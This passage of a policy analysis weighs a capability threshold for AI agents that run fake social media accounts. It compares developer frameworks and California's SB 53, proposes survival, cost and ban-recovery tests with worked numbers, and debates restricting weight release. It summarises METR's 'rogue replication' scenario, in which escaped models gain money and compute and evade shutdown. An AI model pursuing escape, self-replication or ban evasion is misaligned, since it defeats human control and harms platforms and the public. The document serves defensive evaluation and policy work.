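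California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, describes the law's main requirement as publishing a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. The law also covers incident reports and whistleblower protections, and exempts smaller companies. It leaves developers to decide which test results call for which controls.

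To meet SB 53's threshold for catastrophe, as OpenAI summarizes it, a model must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses from a single incident. A propaganda network would almost never meet this threshold. Fraud might, because OpenAI's framework also covers autonomous conduct that would be theft if a person did it. An agent network that took $10,000 from each of 100,000 people would reach $1 billion, though someone could argue that each theft was a separate incident.

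| Rule | Status | Manipulation | Autonomy or replication | Running many accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Voluntary | Dropped in April 2025 | Research categories, without the controls for tracked risks | No |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Written to meet legal duties | Yes, but no levels | Levels for loss of control, mostly exploratory | Mentions coordinated campaigns; no threshold |
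| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Voluntary | One exploratory level | A level for models that could undermine human control | No |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Voluntary | No | Sabotage and automated research only | No |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Written to meet legal duties | Yes, with tiers | Loss of control | Part of the manipulation test |
| EU Code of Practice | A way to comply with the AI Act | Yes; companies set thresholds | Loss of control | Not separately |
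| SB 53 | Law | No separate category | Loss of control and serious autonomous crimes | No |

### Rogue replication, the nearest threshold based on autonomy

A model that could survive on the internet without an owner would have many of the skills needed to run accounts. In 2024, METR described how this might happen and called it "rogue replication". First, someone steals or releases a model, or it escapes its developer's control. Agents running on the model then earn or steal money and use it to obtain computing power for more copies of themselves, which bring in more money. They spread across enough hidden or scattered machines that the authorities cannot shut them all down. Eventually there are enough of them to do serious damage.

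An account network resembles this in its later stages, when it has to replace what it loses and evade people trying to remove it. OpenAI's highest level for loss of control includes an ability to "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", which would also describe a network recovering from bans.

A self-replication threshold would probably trigger controls on these agents too late, because a model might be able to run a thousand accounts long before it could replicate. An operator who pays the bills doesn't need a model that can steal its own parameters or earn money. A model that copies itself between servers but never opens a social media account could also trigger the threshold.

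General measures of autonomy may not show whether a model can run online accounts. In 2024, Anthropic's policy referred to an autonomy test based on tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The best agents can now finish software tasks that take about a week, yet they may be far less capable on websites. They would already have crossed a threshold based on programming, whether or not they could keep one persona going for a month.

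### Four possible measures

The measures below are a construction from the evidence on earlier operations and tests. No developer or regulator has adopted them as a set.

**Accounts per supervising hour** is the measure of supervision used earlier, which was about 1.3 at the Internet Research Agency. It shows whether the model has replaced human work or only moved it from writing posts to repairing failures.

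**Thirty-day survival** is the share of accounts still working after a month on a platform with its real defences in place. Simulated bans are a poor substitute, because the simulation's designers decide what gets an account banned.

The tester calculates the cost per surviving account by dividing all spending by the number of accounts left at the end, then compares it with the cost of paid workers doing the same job. Existing thresholds already use similar comparisons. Anthropic's research threshold, for example, depends on whether models could replace its researchers at no more than five times the cost.

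To test recovery after bans, the platform removes part of the network all at once, and the tester measures how much of it the agents restore without a person's help. The number of real followers regained is a better measure than the number of accounts, which would make recovery look too easy because a new account on X costs about ten cents.

The test would need a minimum standard of work, such as holding conversations with strangers for the whole month, because a simple timer could do very well on supervision and cost. Judges who did not know which accounts agents ran could check whether each persona stayed consistent. The tester should also run a version without a language model, because only the difference between the two results is due to the model. Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds use a similar baseline, comparing harm with what would happen without generative AI.

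The platform would have to agree to the test, and the accounts should post harmless material, as the NATO centre's accounts did. The platform's moderators should not know which accounts belong to the tester, or they might find them too easily. Ideally, any strangers the agents talked to would be volunteers, which would avoid repeating the Reddit experiment but make the conversations somewhat less realistic.

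### A test with 1,000 accounts

Suppose agents start with 1,000 accounts on X, and 400 are still working after 30 days. If the same share of the remaining accounts disappears each day, an average of about 655 are active during the month. If one person supervises them for two hours a day, the network has about 330 active accounts for each daily hour of supervision.

At the earlier estimate of 23 cents per account per day, the computing costs about $4,500. Supervision at $30 an hour adds $1,800, and the accounts cost $100. The total is about $6,400, or $16 for each of the 400 surviving accounts.

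Suppose paid workers start with another 1,000 accounts and keep 600, because people make fewer suspicious mistakes. At 45 minutes per account per day and $3 an hour, the workers cost nearly $53,000.

| Measure | Agents | Paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts per supervising or working hour | About 330 | About 1.3 |
| Accounts surviving 30 days | 40% | 60% |
| Cost per surviving account | $16 | $88 |

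The agents lose more accounts than hired people do, but each surviving account costs less than a fifth as much. This advantage depends more on how many accounts survive than on the price of computing. If only 5% of the agents' accounts lasted the month, each surviving account would cost about $82, and an operator might as well hire people. Better detection could therefore remove most of the saving, even if the model stayed just as capable.

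To test recovery, the platform then removes 200 of the agents' 400 accounts. The agents open 200 new ones within two days but regain only a tenth of the lost followers over the next month. The measured recovery therefore depends heavily on whether the platform counts accounts or followers.

A real test would need more than one network, because a platform that discovers a network tends to remove much of it together. If accounts survived independently of each other, a tester who ran 1,000 accounts and saw 400 survive could say with 95% confidence that the true survival rate was between about 37% and 43%. In the extreme case, where whole networks survive or disappear, a tester who ran the same 1,000 accounts as 20 networks of 50 and saw eight networks survive would also report 40%, but the confidence interval would run from 19% to 64%. That is too wide to say with much confidence that a model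 had crossed a 25% threshold.

### Which controls for which level

The cut-offs in this table are illustrative. A developer would have to set them after trying the test on several models.

| Level | Test result | Controls on a model the developer hosts | Release of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Fewer than 100 accounts per supervising hour, or survival below 25%, or at least half the workers' cost | Ordinary monitoring and bans | Allowed |
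| Scaling | At least 100 accounts per hour, 25% survival and less than half the workers' cost | Monitoring across customers, and identity checks for those who run browser agents in bulk | Withheld until platforms can catch most networks that use the model |
| Self-repair | As for scaling, and agents regain at least half the followers lost in a mass ban within a month | Bulk use of social media agents only for vetted customers | Withheld |

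The agents in the example reach the scaling level. They would drop to the assistance level if repairs raised supervision from two hours a day to seven, because the network would then have only about 94 accounts per hour of supervision. A model that became more reliable at using websites could therefore move up a level even if its writing stayed the same.

Monitoring across customers matters because operators divide their work among accounts. The man in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts, each of which may have looked unremarkable on its own. Identity checks would make dividing the work harder, but people would buy and sell AI accounts as they do social media accounts. The dating-app studio, for example, got its access to Claude through resellers.

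Vetting users has a precedent in biology, where Anthropic blocks certain requests by default and exempts trusted users who need them. The drawback of blocking bulk social media use by default is that much of it is legitimate. A marketing agency that manages 200 restaurants' accounts may look much like an influence network to an AI company, so asking the agency to identify itself would do less damage than refusing to serve it.

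The table restricts the release of model weights one level earlier than it restricts access to a hosted model, because none of the other controls works once people have downloaded the weights.

### Whether such a threshold is worth having

Supporters of a threshold have a strong case when a model's weights are released. A developer that finds a hosted model running fake accounts can change the filters the same day, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Google DeepMind acknowledges that releasing weights may let people remove any safeguard. By comparison, the month of agent activity in the example costs about $6,400, although the staff and the platform's cooperation would cost more.

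Opponents can answer that if one company withholds its weights, an operator can download another's. The operators in the 2026 campaigns reportedly used Chinese open-weight models. Supporters reply that this holds only once a comparable model is public, and that delaying the first such release by several months would give platforms time to prepare, provided the developer shared its test results with them.

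Supporters also argue that platforms notice harm late. Bogus Bylines had been placing articles for at least 15 months before OpenAI exposed it, and a persona can win somebody's trust in private without visibly breaking any rules. But this is a better argument for monitoring than for a threshold. AI developers can sometimes see a campaign while the operator is still planning it, and they can watch for that whether or not the model has reached the threshold.

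Opponents of a threshold can first point out that most of the documented influence operations reached few real people, and that those that got furthest relied on journalists, state media or an email to a school. Delaying a useful model because it might run a thousand ignored accounts would certainly hurt the developer's customers, while the harm it would prevent is doubtful. Supporters can reply that people or scripts still did several of the five jobs in most of those operations, so their reach is weak evidence about more autonomous networks. That is fair, but the same reply would justify a threshold for almost any ability that nobody has yet used. Supporters have a better argument in harms that need no large audience. The dating apps' personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and the agent that impersonated an Iranian activist had to convince only his contacts.

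Opponents can add that labour is already cheap. A government that wants 1,000 fake citizens can afford $53,000 a month, and the Internet Research Agency managed without AI. The saving matters much more to a small firm or a local party, the kind of user OpenAI had in mind when it wrote its middle level for cyberattacks. Employing many workers also increases the risk of exposure, because they talk to reporters and hackers can leak their office files. Much of what outsiders know about the Russian agency came from such files. A network that one person supervises for two hours a day has far fewer potential witnesses.

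OpenAI's preference for monitoring also rests on the argument that rules on use fit this harm better than limits on ability. Anthropic's usage policy, as archived by ConductAtlas, already forbids influence operations with any Claude model. A capability threshold would have missed most of the documented cases, because a model needs no unusual ability to write 50 posts or a polished article. Supporters of thresholds can accept this for hosted models and still object that a usage policy cannot be enforced in practice on a private copy of a model in Tehran.

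On this evidence, a threshold looks worthwhile for decisions about releasing weights. It would add less for hosted models, since developers already monitor for influence operations and can tighten access when they find a new kind of misuse. That assessment could change if live tests showed that a new model's accounts lasted as long as those run by paid workers. Platforms would then be failing to stop automated accounts, and waiting for misuse to appear would be much harder to defend.

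The companies whose decisions matter most may be the least likely to adopt such a threshold. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers and listed safety frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. IntelEye's agents ran on DeepSeek, so a voluntary threshold adopted in California would not have affected them. The EU, however, can impose duties on any company that offers a sufficiently advanced model in Europe, even if the company releases the weights for free.
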